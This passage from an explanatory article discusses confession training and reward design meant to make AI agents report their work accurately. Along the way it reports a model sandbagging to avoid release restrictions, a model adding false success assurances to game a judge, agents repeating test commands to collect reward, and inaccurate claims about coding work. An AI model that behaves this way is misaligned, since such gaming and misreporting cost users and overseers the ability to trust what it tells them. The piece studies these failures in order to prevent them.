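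This argument depends on the model having a specific fault to report. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* objects that if the model says "this is fine", verifying the confession is as hard as checking the original answer. The objection is strong for agents' reports, because a checker can confirm an admitted fault by finding a single skipped test but has to check the whole run to confirm that nothing went wrong.

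Training had little effect on confessions when the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to say explicitly that it had failed an objective. In one test, where a model deliberately performs badly to avoid restrictions on its release, confessions appeared to decline. Barak and colleagues found that most of the additional misses were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say why.

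The judge doesn't need to know what happened, so developers can use confessions on any training task. But the judge may then reward an account that seems accurate without checking it against the environment state. According to OpenAI, the remaining errors mostly occurred when the model was confused or didn't realize it had made a mistake. For example, an agent that wrongly believes its 212 tests cover every case won't confess that some are missing. Many of the false claims that Yang and colleagues found in coding sessions were of this kind.

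OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept and trained the model on a relatively small scale. A confession also leaves the original report unchanged, so a user who reads only the report would still see the false claim.

### Rewards computed from records

A reward that depends on text can teach a model to write reassuring text. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model learned to simulate the results of tool calls. The model began adding assurances of success to these results, which raised its scores from a language-model judge without making the simulation more accurate.

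Rewards from records are harder to influence in this way. *C-World* (2026) computes some of its rewards from execution logs, by checking the format and order of tool calls and counting the different sources the agent used. A majority vote of three language models decides other questions, such as whether the task is complete. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes a weakness of such judges. If the reward requires repeated attempts to fix a problem, an agent can run the same test command several times without fixing anything. The paper therefore adds simple checks on individual tool calls that detect repeated or empty commands. These checks can only subtract from the reward, so an agent can't earn points by satisfying them.

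*Learning What to Change* bases rewards on the environment state. A grader that read only the text would have passed 94% of the attempts by the paper's untrained educational agent. The state checks found missing updates in 63 of the 180 trials and unwanted side effects in 84. Many training algorithms learn from differences between attempts at the same task, so a grader that passes nearly all of them provides little to learn from. According to the paper, a reliable reward must verify that the agent made the requested changes, gathered the necessary information before making them, and left protected records alone. None of these requirements covers the agent's account of its work, so an agent that did everything correctly but described it wrongly could apparently still earn the full reward.

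*Reward Engine* comes closer to checking the report itself. It proposes recomputing each criterion from the delivered file, the trajectory and the environment, then returning the result with its evidence. For the weekly report with the wrong completion rate, the result would be "expected 78%, observed 92%: fail". The paper presents reinforcement learning as a possible extension but doesn't test it. A developer could apply the same idea to claim 3 by rerunning the tests and rewarding the agent if the result matches the claim, in addition to any reward for the repair.

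The records also have to be accurate and current. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that a reward can credit an outdated fact if the grader checks it against an old copy of a web page, even when the log is accurate. The reward can also credit work that never happened if the log is wrong, even when the grader checks live pages.

### Claims the grader cannot decide

Suppose a grader scores claims 1 to 6 and ignores claims 9 and 11, because checking those would take several hours. The agent might learn a general habit of accurate reporting, but the reward doesn't directly encourage accuracy about causes or its own reasons. The agent could also avoid penalties by replacing "All 212 tests pass" with "The repair should be reliable", which the grader can't check. As with forecasts, the grader can prevent this by choosing the questions the agent must answer, such as which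 commit it last tested.

The grader then needs a rule for claims that the records can't settle. If it scored them as false, an agent would lose reward for truthfully reporting that it sent no email if the mail log for that day was later lost. It could also lose reward for an honest warning, such as "the restart may have interrupted another user's import". The agent would learn to leave such statements out, and users would lose information they need. If the grader instead scored these claims as true, the agent would benefit from making claims where records were missing, or from working in ways that left no records.

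An undecidable claim should therefore receive neither a reward nor a penalty. The grader can still penalize a false statement about the evidence. If the agent writes "I tested the edit separately" and a complete log contains no such test, that statement is false even if nobody can establish whether the edit fixed the invoices. With the same log, "I did not test the edit separately" is true and checkable, so the grader can reward it.

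Developers can also build tasks in which they know the answer to a question that ordinary records don't answer. They could break the invoice program in a known way, vary which change repairs it, and score the agent's claim about the cause without running a four-way comparison each time. They would still have to run the full comparison on some real repairs to find out whether this training carries over to them.
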